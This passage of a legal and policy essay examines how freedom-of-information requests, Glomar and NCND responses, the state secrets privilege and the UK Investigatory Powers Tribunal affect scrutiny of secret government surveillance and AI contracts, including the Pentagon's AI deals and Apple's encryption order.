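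In the First-tier Tribunal's *Atole Timothy Enaholo v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the judge and two members rejected a blanket approach and said that officials must consider each request on its facts. They still upheld the refusal. They reasoned that technology advances quickly, so a device that sounds implausible may be achievable, and that even a small piece of information about it could help criminals or hostile states. An agency could make the same argument about almost any secret use of AI.

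Enaholo's challenge was not strong. He did not attend the hearing, and his medical records did not support his belief that someone was targeting him with such a device. The tribunal gave less weight to public disclosure because people can already complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal about unlawful surveillance. This reasoning would also apply to stronger cases, but it is sound only if the Investigatory Powers Tribunal is an effective check.

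British requesters have had more success when asking about commercial software. The Surrey case showed that the Information Commissioner can require a police force to say whether it holds information about Palantir.

### The Pentagon's AI contracts

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces. It announced the deals but said little about their terms. The Intercept, an American news site, requested the contracts and sued for them with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government released more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

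The pages show that the companies and the Pentagon had a closer relationship than the announcements suggested. The companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of their own future models and take part in simulated crises with officials. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. The Pentagon hoped to refine the models for areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Later versions of the contracts added products and services, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and commercial confidentiality.

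In an updated OpenAI contract labelled P00003, one disputed passage referred to "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models for national security work that have "minimal refusal rates". A model refuses when it declines to do what a user asks. For example, the public version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes.

The site had requested only final, signed contracts, and nothing it received bore a draft marking. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded version of P00003. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* recounts what happened when its reporters tried to check the clause:

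- A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version.
- Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard this because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
- A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that the document might be a draft but said he wasn't sure. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying.
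- Days later the lawyer said that it was not the final version, and that the correct one would follow at some unspecified time.

OpenAI's spokesman said that the Pentagon had proposed the clause, that the company had rejected it, and that the signed contract did not contain it. The Pentagon said that the document was a draft and that the final contract had no such clause.

Even if OpenAI's account is right, the document shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse. The document from 6 February shows that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003 but not which wording that version contained, so it doesn't settle the matter. A cleared overseer could settle it by reading the signed contract. (The Intercept discloses in its articles that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

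The current terms are even harder to check. On 27 February, OpenAI and the Pentagon extended their agreement to classified networks, after Anthropic had refused to sign a similar extension. The released copy shows that OpenAI engineers may work alongside military staff, including in combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. But the government redacted all the text in the section with the same heading as the one that mentioned refusal rates, and in another section headed "System Oversight".

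The papers released for Google and xAI have no oversight section. This is weak evidence about either company, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements when it published its findings in September 2026.

### How far a request can reach

The contracts show that freedom-of-information requests can produce records of government AI purchases. Once the government has announced a deal, it can no longer plausibly refuse to say whether a contract exists, and the dispute is then over which passages it can withhold.

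Freedom-of-information requests can reveal only part of how agencies use AI. The February agreement shows that OpenAI's models were cleared for classified networks, but not which units use them or for what. The German broadcaster DW reported in May 2026 that the Pentagon had announced agreements with seven companies, including Google and Microsoft, to put AI on those networks. That announcement probably prevents the Pentagon from refusing to confirm that the agreements exist, but it may not help someone who asks the NSA about its own use of these models. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the Pentagon's statements can count against it, but a judge would still require a statement specific enough to cover the NSA.

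The NSA can also refuse to confirm or deny its dealings with private companies. After hackers attacked Google in January 2010, newspapers reported that the company had turned to the NSA for help. A privacy group requested the correspondence, and the NSA gave a Glomar response. The D.C. Circuit upheld that response in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (2012), holding that any relationship or communication between the NSA and a private company is an "activity" that the agency's 1959 statute protects from disclosure. The protection covered even messages that Google might have sent unprompted. The same reasoning would apply to a company that supplies the NSA with AI.

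The NSA has already refused to confirm or deny having records on its use of AI in intelligence gathering, and it could make that its routine answer, as it has for unidentified flying objects. In December 2024 it gave this answer, known as a Glomar response, to The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records, about Immaculate Constellation, an alleged secret programme on such objects. The NSA called this its "standard response" to requests for intelligence records on them.

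The Pentagon, by contrast, denied that the same programme existed. In January 2026 it gave this as its reason for refusing to search a general's emails for the programme's name. The outright denial gave The Black Vault a specific claim to dispute. It appealed, since officials may well write emails about a false rumour, and in May the Pentagon agreed to search.

Requests are unlikely to reveal whether the government used AI in a particular operation unless officials have already discussed it. Under *Wilner*, an agency can admit to a programme and still refuse to say whether it used the programme on particular people, and a court would probably treat individual raids or strikes the same way. If a CIA director praised AI's performance in a named raid, the drone case would help a requester establish that the CIA had records about that use of AI.

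Even then, requesters would not be able to learn what the AI contributed to the operation. The records that would show this, such as the model's output and the analysts' assessments of it, resemble the drone-strike details that Judge Collyer allowed the CIA to keep secret.

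## Can people sue over a programme the United States will not acknowledge?

As well as seeking records, anyone who believes a secret programme has harmed them can sue in an American court, where a judge can order the government to stop, delete what it has collected or pay damages. But the plaintiff must first show that the programme affected them personally, and that is usually the fact the government refuses to confirm or deny.

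Together, the rules on standing and the state secrets privilege require the plaintiff to prove something that the government knows and may lawfully conceal. To have standing, the plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy, but the privilege can keep out the evidence of it. Each rule is sensible by itself, since courts should not rule on imaginary grievances or publish military secrets.

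### The accident report in Reynolds

In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine men. The widows of three civilians on board sued for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force replied that releasing it would harm national security and the development of secret equipment. The trial judge ordered the Air Force to show him the report in private, and when it refused, he ruled for the widows.

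The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) without looking at the report either. Courts still follow the procedure it laid down. Government lawyers summarised the modern version in the Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which they filed in October 2025 in a case about FBI surveillance of mosques:

1. The head of the department that controls the information considers the matter personally and makes a formal claim.
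2. The government satisfies the judge that there is a "reasonable danger" of exposing something that should stay secret. Under *Reynolds*, how hard the judge probes depends on how badly the other side needs the evidence.
3. Once the judge accepts the claim, the privilege is absolute. The plaintiff's need cannot override it, however great.
4. The evidence drops out. If the parties can litigate fairly without it, the case continues. If they can't, the judge dismisses the case.

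The widows' case did continue, because the government had offered to let them question the surviving crew. They settled for $170,000, less than the trial judge had awarded.

In 2000 Judith Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found the declassified report through a website. It described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to fit heat shields that its own orders required, but contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. The families accused the government of deceiving the Supreme Court, but lost in *Herring v. United States* (2005). The appeal court reasoned that the Air Force might have been trying to protect the workings of the B-29 itself.

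That reading is possible, so the report does not prove that officials lied. But the report would have helped the widows prove negligence, and a judge who had read it could have asked whether removing a few lines would protect any real secret.

### Suits over secret contracts

A separate rule ends some lawsuits before anyone considers the evidence. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the estate of William Lloyd sought payment for spying on the Confederacy, which it said President Lincoln had hired him to do for $200 a month. The Supreme Court held that nobody can sue to enforce such a contract, because the lawsuit would reveal what both sides had promised to hide. In *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), the court applied the same rule to a couple who said that the CIA had broken a promise to support them for life. A company that secretly agreed to supply an AI model for espionage would probably also be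 unable to sue if the agency did not pay.

Lawyers disagree about how far *Totten* extends beyond contracts. The ACLU's *Brief in Opposition* (2025), written for the plaintiffs in the mosque case, treats it as a rule for people who knowingly accept secret work and therefore accept the risk that no court will hear their complaint. People the government spies on have not accepted either the work or the risk.

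The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* answered that the Supreme Court had already applied the principle outside contract disputes. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), campaigners wanted the Navy to publish an assessment of the environmental risks of storing nuclear weapons at a site in Hawaii. The Navy could "neither admit nor deny" that it planned to store any there, so the court ended the suit. The Navy might still have had a duty to study the risks internally, but no judge could check whether it had.

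If courts read the Hawaii case broadly, an agency could end many lawsuits just by refusing to confirm or deny the central fact. In surveillance cases, courts have generally not read it that broadly and have considered standing and privilege instead.

### A document the plaintiffs had to forget

In 2004, US officials accidentally gave a top-secret document to lawyers for the Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, an Oregon charity that the Treasury was investigating. The FBI took the copies back. The charity and two of its lawyers believed the document showed that the government had listened to their calls without a warrant, and they sued in 2006.

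Because President Bush had acknowledged the NSA's warrantless wiretapping, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in 2007 that the programme's existence was no longer a state secret, but that the document still was. The plaintiffs could not use the document or describe it from memory, and without it they could not show that anyone had listened to them in particular.

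The trial judge, Vaughn Walker, then held that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a 1978 law that regulates intelligence wiretaps inside the United States, overrode the privilege. In 2010 he concluded from public evidence alone that the government had wiretapped the plaintiffs illegally, and he later awarded each lawyer $20,400. The Ninth Circuit reversed the award in 2012 because Congress had not allowed people to claim such damages from the government itself. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that FISA does not override the privilege.

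### Injuries too uncertain to count

*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) made standing harder to establish. In 2008 Congress had allowed the government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued at once. They said their work involved talking to likely targets, and that some of them were already flying abroad to avoid using the phone.

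The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. It said that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that theirs depended on a chain of guesses:

- The government would target their foreign contacts.
- It would use this law rather than some other power.
- The secret court that supervises such surveillance would approve.
- The interception would succeed.
- It would pick up the plaintiffs' own conversations.

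The air fares did not give the plaintiffs standing, because people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never come. The four dissenters thought a high probability of interception should be enough.

One suggestion was that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs' communications. The majority objected that a terrorist could then sue to find out whether he was under surveillance, since the judge's decision to hear or dismiss the case would reveal this. Officials use the same reasoning to defend NCND. It is sound for an individual target, but much weaker for a programme that collects everybody's data, because a ruling that the programme affected one person would not reveal whether the government suspected them.

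The court added that others could still challenge the law. For example, a defendant could do so if prosecutors gave notice that they were using evidence from this surveillance. Prosecutors had not been giving that notice, and started only later in 2013.

### Surveillance of the internet's cables

*Jewel v. NSA* tested whether better evidence would help. Carolyn Jewel and other customers of the phone company AT&T sued the NSA in 2008. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, had come forward with company documents about equipment in San Francisco that copied internet traffic into a locked room. The trial judge, Jeffrey White, held that Klein could not say from his own knowledge what happened inside the room.

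White later read classified evidence and decided in 2019 that he could not safely rule even on whether the plaintiffs had standing, because either answer might reveal a secret. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2021 that the plaintiffs had not proved standing, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, got past that obstacle. After the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked details of the agency's surveillance, the government acknowledged a programme called Upstream, which collects communications from the cables that carry internet traffic in and out of the country. Wikimedia argued that its own communications were so numerous and widespread that the NSA must be copying some of them. A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2015 for lack of standing, but the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, revived Wikimedia's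 part of it.

When the case came back to the Fourth Circuit in 2021, the judges accepted that Wikimedia had enough evidence of standing to go to trial, but they still dismissed the case. Judge Albert Diaz reasoned that the government could not defend itself without revealing how Upstream works and where, according to SecurityWeek's *Court Rejects Lawsuit Against NSA on “State Secrets” Grounds*. The government had suggested that the NSA might, in theory, be filtering out Wikimedia's traffic. Judge Diana Gribbon Motz, dissenting, objected that courts would now dismiss suits even when the government's only defences were "far-fetched hypotheticals".

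The Supreme Court refused to review the decision in February 2023. The ACLU later pointed out that government lawyers, in opposing review, had told the justices that the relevant part of the opinion gave only one judge's view and bound no court. The decision may therefore count for little as precedent, but it ended Wikimedia's case after eight years.

### A secret that everybody knew

The Supreme Court decided two state secrets cases in March 2022. In one, *United States v. Zubaydah*, the Guantanamo prisoner Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA had earlier held and tortured abroad, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a criminal investigation in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA held him there. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *In one week at the US Supreme Court, state secrets prevail twice* notes that the location was hardly secret.

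The government still won. Justice Stephen Breyer accepted in his opinion that official confirmation could make foreign partners doubt the CIA's promises of secrecy. The contractors no longer worked for the agency, but the court treated their testimony as equivalent to a statement by the CIA.

In freedom-of-information cases, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit does not treat disclosures by a Senate committee or another federal agency as official acknowledgement by the CIA. The two positions are legally compatible because the contractors had run the interrogations, while the Senate committee had only investigated them. In practice, though, people outside the agency cannot say enough to count as official acknowledgement, and the privilege may stop people who know enough to confirm a secret from testifying.

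### The informant in the mosques

The other case, *FBI v. Fazaga*, is ongoing. In 2006 and 2007 Craig Monteilh, a fitness instructor, pretended to convert to Islam and spied on mosques in southern California for the FBI, in an investigation called Operation Flex. According to the plaintiffs, FBI agents told him to gather information on as many Muslims as possible and to focus on the most devout. They say he hid a recording device in his car keys and left them behind to capture conversations when he was out of the room. Worshippers eventually reported him to the FBI for trying to incite violence.

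The imam Yassir Fazaga and two other Muslims sued in 2011, alleging illegal searches and religious discrimination. The FBI had already admitted that Monteilh was its informant, so the plaintiffs had a known operation and a willing witness. But the FBI would neither confirm nor deny his account of his work. Attorney General Eric Holder claimed the privilege over whom the FBI had investigated, why, and with what sources and methods. In a public statement to the court, the FBI said that Operation Flex had focused on fewer than 25 people and aimed to prevent terrorism. It added that its policy barred investigations based solely on religion, and that every investigation in the operation was subject to internal oversight. It did not identify the people investigated or say why it had chosen them.

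The government asked the court to dismiss the discrimination claims, arguing that it could not disprove them without this secret information. Judge Cormac Carney read the classified submissions and agreed in 2012. He also dismissed most of the search claims on secrecy grounds, though the government had not asked him to. Carney acknowledged that the privilege "may unfortunately mean the sacrifice of individual liberties", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Dismisses Case Based on State Secrets Privilege*.

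Under a policy Attorney General Eric Holder announced in 2009, the Justice Department was supposed to refer credible allegations to an inspector general when secrecy kept them out of court. The Federation of American Scientists could not find out whether the department had ever done so, and the department had refused to tell Congress.

The Ninth Circuit revived the discrimination claims in 2020, reasoning that FISA, which requires judges to examine certain surveillance records in private, displaced the privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in 2022 but left open whether the privilege justified dismissing the case.

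In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit revived the claims again, on a different ground, in *Yassir Fazaga v. FBI*. It accepted that some of the information was properly secret, but held that the government could not have the claims dismissed merely by saying it needed that information for its defence. The government had to show that the defence would succeed. A judge might decide this by reading the evidence in private, or by using unclassified summaries or an expert with security clearance, and the government could object if it thought these methods unsafe.

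### The witness changes his story

In June 2025 Monteilh began emailing the lawyers on both sides to take back his sworn declarations. He described them as "50-60% lies" or half-truths, said the plaintiffs' lawyers had knowingly helped him, and claimed that the FBI had lawfully followed specific evidence. He said he had organised the lawsuit as revenge on the FBI for letting him go to prison.

The Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court either to overturn the Ninth Circuit's ruling or to send the case back because of the recantation. It argued that only Monteilh and the agents knew what the agents had told him to do. The ACLU replied that courts are suspicious of witnesses who recant, and that worshippers could testify to what they had seen him do. But it agreed that the trial judge should investigate.

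On 6 April 2026 the Supreme Court vacated the 2024 ruling (*Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners, v. Yassir Fazaga, et al* (2026)). The justices told the Ninth Circuit to return the case to the trial court, which must reconsider the government's request for dismissal in light of recent events (Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026)). A lawyer for the plaintiffs said that the government's attempt to get the case dismissed "did not work" (Center for Immigration Law and Policy's *CILP Response to SCOTUS Decision on Muslim American Surveillance Case* (2026)). The case has not been dismissed so far, but the plaintiffs have lost the ruling that protected them, and the justices did not say whether that ruling was right.

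The case is now before Judge David Carter. In August 2026 Monteilh balked when Carter demanded that he affirm his allegations against the FBI and the lawyers, according to a Politico story relayed in Raw Story's *'This is ridiculous'* (2026). On 28 September Carter met Monteilh privately to deal with any state secrets before his testimony. MyNewsLA's *Former FBI Informant to Testify in Mosque Surveillance Suit* (2026) also reports that the government had recently handed over video that Monteilh filmed inside mosques.

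The next day Carter set another hearing for 6 October and asked for every note Monteilh had written for his FBI handlers, to compare with the government's copies. Monteilh said his emails with the FBI would reveal more than the notes, according to MyNewsLA's *Fed Judge Seeks More Info on Mosque Surveillance Suit* (2026).

Neither of Monteilh's accounts is strong evidence by itself. The FBI's written instructions to him would be better evidence of whether agents targeted people for their religion, and the government has already declassified at least one of them. If Carter can decide the case from such documents, he may not need to resolve the privilege dispute. No court has decided whether the FBI discriminated against the plaintiffs, fifteen years after they sued.

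### Programmes that leaked

Courts have ruled on secret surveillance when a leak forced the government to acknowledge it. In June 2013, less than four months after the Supreme Court's decision in *Clapper v. Amnesty*, newspapers published a secret court order that Snowden had leaked. The order required Verizon, a phone company, to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls, but not the content of those calls. Officials confirmed the order was real.

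The ACLU was a Verizon customer, so it no longer had to guess whether its records had been collected. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit held that the ACLU had standing to sue and that the programme was illegal. The government had relied on a law that let it obtain records "relevant" to an investigation, and the judges did not accept that everyone's phone records were relevant. The secret surveillance court had approved the collection for years, at times based on inaccurate NSA statements. Weeks after the Second Circuit ruled, Congress passed a law ending the programme.

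*United States v. Moalin* (2020) arose from a prosecution. A jury had convicted Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, and three other men of sending money to the Somali armed group al-Shabaab. Moalin's lawyers were able to challenge the phone records programme because, after the Snowden leak, officials defended it by telling Congress that it had led them to him.

The Ninth Circuit held that the collection had been illegal, but it upheld the convictions because the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. The judges had read the classified file and wrote that it contradicted officials' public claims about how much the programme had helped, a contradiction an outsider could not have discovered.

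Acknowledgement was necessary in both cases, but it is not always enough. Wikimedia lost its challenge to Upstream even though the government had acknowledged that programme too. The phone records programme was easier to challenge because it covered every customer and the legal question was simple. Judges did not need to know how the NSA analysed the records to decide whether the law allowed the government to collect them all.

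### Should secret evidence decide a case?

The government argues that courts should exclude secret evidence altogether and never use it to decide who wins. In the Department of Justice's view, each reading creates some risk of a leak, even if only a judge sees the papers. If the proof that a plaintiff's claim is false is secret, the government would have to show it to a court or abandon a good defence, and might then pay to settle worthless claims.

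An older case, *Molerio v. FBI* (1984), shows that the worry about false claims is reasonable. A man said the FBI had refused him a job because of his father's political activities. Antonin Scalia, then an appeal judge, read the bureau's secret explanation and found that the real reason had nothing to do with the father. He thought it would be a "mockery of justice" to let a jury hear the man's claim without that explanation.

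But Scalia knew that the claim was false because he had looked at the evidence. The plaintiffs' lawyers in *Fazaga* say that the government wants dismissal without that check. They argue that courts ordinarily exclude privileged evidence for both sides and let the trial go on. If the government can end a case merely because secret evidence is relevant to its defence, it can do so even when the evidence would show that it broke the law. The D.C. Circuit warned in 2007 that too loose a rule would end virtually every case in which the government successfully claimed the privilege.

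The lawyers also point out that judges already read classified papers in freedom-of-information cases, criminal trials and wiretap applications. The Department of Justice answers that a judge in an information case decides only whether the government has properly classified the records. It adds that prosecutors can drop a criminal charge to protect a secret, but the government cannot drop a lawsuit that someone else has brought.

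This is a fair distinction, but it has little to do with the danger of leaks, because judges at all three levels had already received classified submissions in *Fazaga*. The Ninth Circuit's innovation was to require a judge to use such material to decide whether the defence was valid. The plaintiffs could still lose on evidence they never saw, without anyone like the special advocate in British closed proceedings to contest it for them. But a judge would have tested that evidence, whereas the government's rule does not require anyone outside the executive branch to do so.

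Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, objected more broadly in his *Zubaydah* dissent. He thought the ruling might spare the government "some further modest measure of embarrassment" but would not protect any secret. He cited *Reynolds* as a case in which the privilege had hidden something embarrassing, and wanted judges to examine privilege claims more closely. His point about Zubaydah's location is persuasive as it applies to the public, but it does not fully answer Breyer's argument that the CIA's foreign partners care about official confirmation.

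Congress may be able to change the state secrets privilege. The government says the privilege comes partly from the president's constitutional powers, which would limit how far Congress could change it. The Constitutional Accountability Center argues in *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* that judges created the privilege as an ordinary rule of evidence, borrowing heavily from English law. The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in 2022.

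### A lawsuit over an AI flag

Suppose border officers question an American accountant for hours every time she comes home from abroad. She suspects that an intelligence agency's AI system has read her messages and flagged her as a threat. The agency will not confirm or deny that it has such a system. She sues, asking a judge to order the agency to delete the flag.

Her first problem is causation, and her case will probably end there. The questioning is a real injury, but she has to connect it to the AI. That connection requires four steps: the agency has the system, the system processed her messages, it flagged her, and the officers acted on that flag. If each step is 70% likely given the ones before, the whole chain is 24% likely. The majority in *Clapper v. Amnesty* distrusted chains of guesses for much the same reason, although judges don't multiply probabilities like this.

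A leaked manual describing the system might make a plaintiff's claim plausible enough for her case to continue. She could then ask the agency whether it had flagged her. The head of the agency would claim the state secrets privilege, arguing that real suspects could bring the same lawsuit to learn whether the system had flagged them. The agency could make this argument even if it had never heard of her. If the judge accepted it, the plaintiff would have no evidence of the flag and the case would end for lack of standing. *Al-Haramain* suggests that she could not use a printout of her own score even if a contractor had mistakenly emailed it to her.

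If the agency publicly admitted to running the system on every international message, she could argue, as the ACLU did in the phone records case, that it must have scanned hers. That would give her standing to challenge the scanning, but not the flag that hurts her, because the admission would not reveal whom the system had flagged.

Even if she could prove that she was flagged, the agency might say that an analyst had checked the flag and found independent reasons for concern. To prove this, the agency would have to reveal the analyst's sources, and perhaps how the model works. A court that followed Judge Diaz's reasoning would dismiss the case at this point. The Ninth Circuit's 2024 ruling would have required a judge to determine first whether the analyst's reasons existed and were good enough, but the Supreme Court has set that ruling aside.

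She might learn more if prosecutors charged her with a crime. They would have to tell her if they planned to use evidence derived from certain kinds of intelligence surveillance, and her lawyers could then argue that the surveillance was illegal. But that duty concerns how the government obtained her messages, and it does not clearly require prosecutors to say that an AI system picked them out.

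## How have British and European courts handled the refusal?

If the accountant lived in Britain, she could complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. She would need some reason to think an intelligence agency might have monitored her, but not proof, because the judges can read the agency's files. They can rule in her favour even if the agency has never confirmed anything to her. If they rule against her, she will probably not find out whether the AI system exists.

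### Evidence the complainant cannot see

The intelligence services must give the Investigatory Powers Tribunal whatever documents it requires, and the tribunal can check that they have done so. In the case of the journalist Vincent Kearney, the tribunal pointed out that it can call on the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who supervises official surveillance, to send inspectors into an agency's offices to look for missing papers, a power that ordinary courts do not have.

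The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's rules forbid it to publish anything that would damage national security, however strong the public interest in knowing. Its hearings can therefore have three parts. When Apple challenged a secret government order in September 2026, anyone could attend the open part. The private part excluded the campaign groups that had brought a related case, and the closed part excluded both the groups and Apple. Jason Beer, counsel to the tribunal, argued on behalf of whichever parties were excluded. The tribunal wrote a judgment for each part and published one of them (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026).

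Counsel to the tribunal works for the judges, who can ask counsel to put the excluded side's case. A special advocate acts only for the excluded party, but usually cannot discuss the case with that person after reading the secret papers. Under either arrangement, an error in the secret papers may go uncorrected because nobody can ask the excluded person about it. For example, an MI5 file might place a man at a meeting in Leeds on a day when he was in hospital.

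In 2013, Parliament allowed ordinary civil courts to hold closed proceedings. Before that, if the British government would not reveal its evidence, it could either leave the evidence out and risk losing or concede the case. In the United States, secrecy is more likely to hurt the plaintiff, because the judge may dismiss the claim. Closed proceedings therefore help the British government defend itself and also help some claimants win.

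### Ruling on assumed facts

In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks described a programme called Tempora, in which GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, reportedly copied traffic from undersea internet cables. Liberty, Privacy International and other campaign groups complained to the tribunal. The government would neither confirm nor deny that Tempora existed.

The tribunal avoided this problem by using assumed facts. Both sides agreed on a description of what GCHQ might be doing, and the judges heard public argument about whether that conduct would be lawful. In December 2014 they held that the law allowed it, without finding that Tempora existed.

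The groups still gained something from the case, during which the government published a summary of its internal rules for handling material from America's NSA. In February 2015 the tribunal held that Britain's arrangements for receiving that material had been unlawful until then, because the public could not have known what the safeguards were.

The judges also examined in secret what GCHQ had done to the groups. In June 2015 they ruled that it had broken its own procedures when handling the communications of two of the groups, Amnesty International and South Africa's Legal Resources Centre. They first named an Egyptian group instead of Amnesty by mistake, and corrected this nine days later. Amnesty's American branch had lost a case in the US Supreme Court two years earlier because it could not show that anyone would intercept its communications.

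### What "no determination" means

The other groups in that case learned only that the tribunal had made no determination in their favour. The law limits the tribunal to this reply when a complaint fails. The reply can mean either that the agency did nothing to the complainant or that it did something lawful.

Suppose 100 people complain about an agency. The agency has never monitored 90 of them, has lawfully monitored 8 and has unlawfully monitored 2. If the tribunal decides every case correctly, 98 people get the same reply. This protects the 8 lawful investigations, but the other 90 people will never learn that they weren't monitored. None of the 98 can tell whether the judges misunderstood the evidence.

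Malcolm Kennedy, who believed the authorities were intercepting his calls, received this reply and took Britain to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2010 the court let him challenge the surveillance law without proving that anyone had listened to him. It then held that the tribunal's restrictions had not denied him a fair trial. It noted that a successful complainant would get a reasoned decision and information about the findings of fact.

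The European court's Grand Chamber went further in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), describing the tribunal as a robust and effective remedy. It also ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated human rights, partly because no independent body authorised it. The judges were assessing the tribunal's powers and procedures, but these work only if agencies give it honest evidence, and the *Beth* case showed that MI5 has not always done so.

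### What a successful complainant learns

A ruling in a complainant's favour normally confirms that the agency did something to them. In 2015 the tribunal upheld a complaint by Sami al-Saadi, a Libyan dissident who had brought the case with another dissident, Abdel-Hakim Belhadj. It found that GCHQ held two documents containing al-Saadi's confidential legal communications, and ordered the agency to destroy them. Michael Burton, then the tribunal's president, held that NCND could still limit how much the judges explained when they ruled for a complainant.

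Vincent Kearney's case shows how little that explanation may contain. He was the BBC's home affairs correspondent in Northern Ireland from 2006 to 2019. Documents that emerged in someone else's case were the only reason he learned that public bodies had obtained his phone data. In September 2025, 16 months after he and the BBC complained, MI5 conceded that it had breached his rights in 2006 and 2009. It said it had acted in good faith under an official code that did not yet require special care with journalists' sources.

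MI5 then released summaries of some of its paperwork, but these did not include how many applications it had made for Kearney's data, what periods they covered or exactly what it had obtained. He and the BBC asked for those details, and for confirmation of any other monitoring of him or his colleagues. They said that without this information they could not explain how the surveillance had harmed them.

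On 12 December 2025 the tribunal refused. It held that NCND is a practice, not a rule of law, and that judges may decide whether an agency's reliance on it is rational. But judges must normally accept the agency's view of the danger, and the tribunal found nothing irrational in MI5's position. It gave some of its reasons only in a closed judgment.

The judges agreed with MI5 that agencies do not have to apply NCND uniformly. If one admission forced an agency to make more, agencies would stop making admissions, and a strict rule might also require them to withhold facts they could safely reveal.

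Kearney's lack of detail mattered less than his lawyers had feared, because the judges had the original documents. In *BBC & Kearney and Moore v PSNI and Others* (2026), published in July, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal set out what MI5 had sought. In 2006 MI5 applied for Kearney's billing records and for the names and addresses behind several numbers that had been in contact with his phone. In 2009 it wanted all his call data to identify his sources.

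MI5 had admitted only that it had followed the wrong procedure. At the closed hearing, it asked for time to produce evidence that the surveillance had been proportionate. The judges refused because the state has to justify such intrusions and MI5 had left it too late. They found that the secret originals had the same defects as the public summaries, and ruled that the surveillance had been disproportionate as well as unlawful.

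Kearney won £10,000 in damages from MI5 and £10,000 from the PSNI, which had also obtained his data. He said no court had previously ordered MI5 to pay damages to a journalist, according to the Irish Examiner's *'A tremendous victory for journalism'*.

The same judgment made no determination in favour of the BBC's other staff or of Christopher Moore, who had brought a parallel claim. There was no open evidence in Moore's case, and the judges dealt with it publicly in two sentences.

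### Apple's secret order

On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had secretly ordered Apple to keep a way of reading data its customers store on iCloud. Such an order is called a technical capability notice, and the company that receives one may not reveal it. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the encryption keys on customers' devices, so Apple cannot read the data. Later that month Apple withdrew the feature in Britain.

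Apple also went to the tribunal. The government wanted to keep the case's existence secret and asked the judges to leave the hearing off their public list. The judges called this a "truly extraordinary step" and published the date, the case number and their own names. They did not name Apple, but journalists had already reported that it was suing. Eleven media organisations, three campaign groups and five members of the US Congress wrote to object to the secrecy.

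In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, published on 7 April 2025, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected the claim that revealing even the "bare details" of the case would harm national security. It named the parties and the subject of the dispute but kept its reasons private. It also declined to confirm or deny that the notice existed, saying that its judgment should not be taken as a sign that the press reports were accurate or inaccurate.

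That July the tribunal ordered the government to agree assumed facts with Apple, so that it could hear as much of the case as possible in public over seven days in early 2026. The hearing never took place. The government reportedly withdrew the notice and issued a narrower one aimed at British users, and the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. Apple had to start again in July 2026.

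Freedom-of-information requests about the notice were no more successful. In February 2026 the Information Commissioner let the Home Office refuse to confirm or deny that it held information about the notice (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)).

By September 2026 the government was still arguing that confirmation would damage national security. Its witness said that ministers and officials had consistently neither confirmed nor denied the notice. The Times and the Financial Times had cited government sources, but the Home Office said it had investigated and found none. The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that the Home Office gave no details of those investigations and had produced no assessment that the tribunal's disclosures in April 2025 had done any harm.

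On 19 November the tribunal ruled against the government and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, sets out the main findings:

- Officials had briefed the newspapers, and ministers, senior officials or political advisers had authorised them to do it.
- The government had let Apple brief senior American officials, which was another clear departure from its policy.
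- "Anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice, and Google's chatbot would give the answer to anyone who asked.

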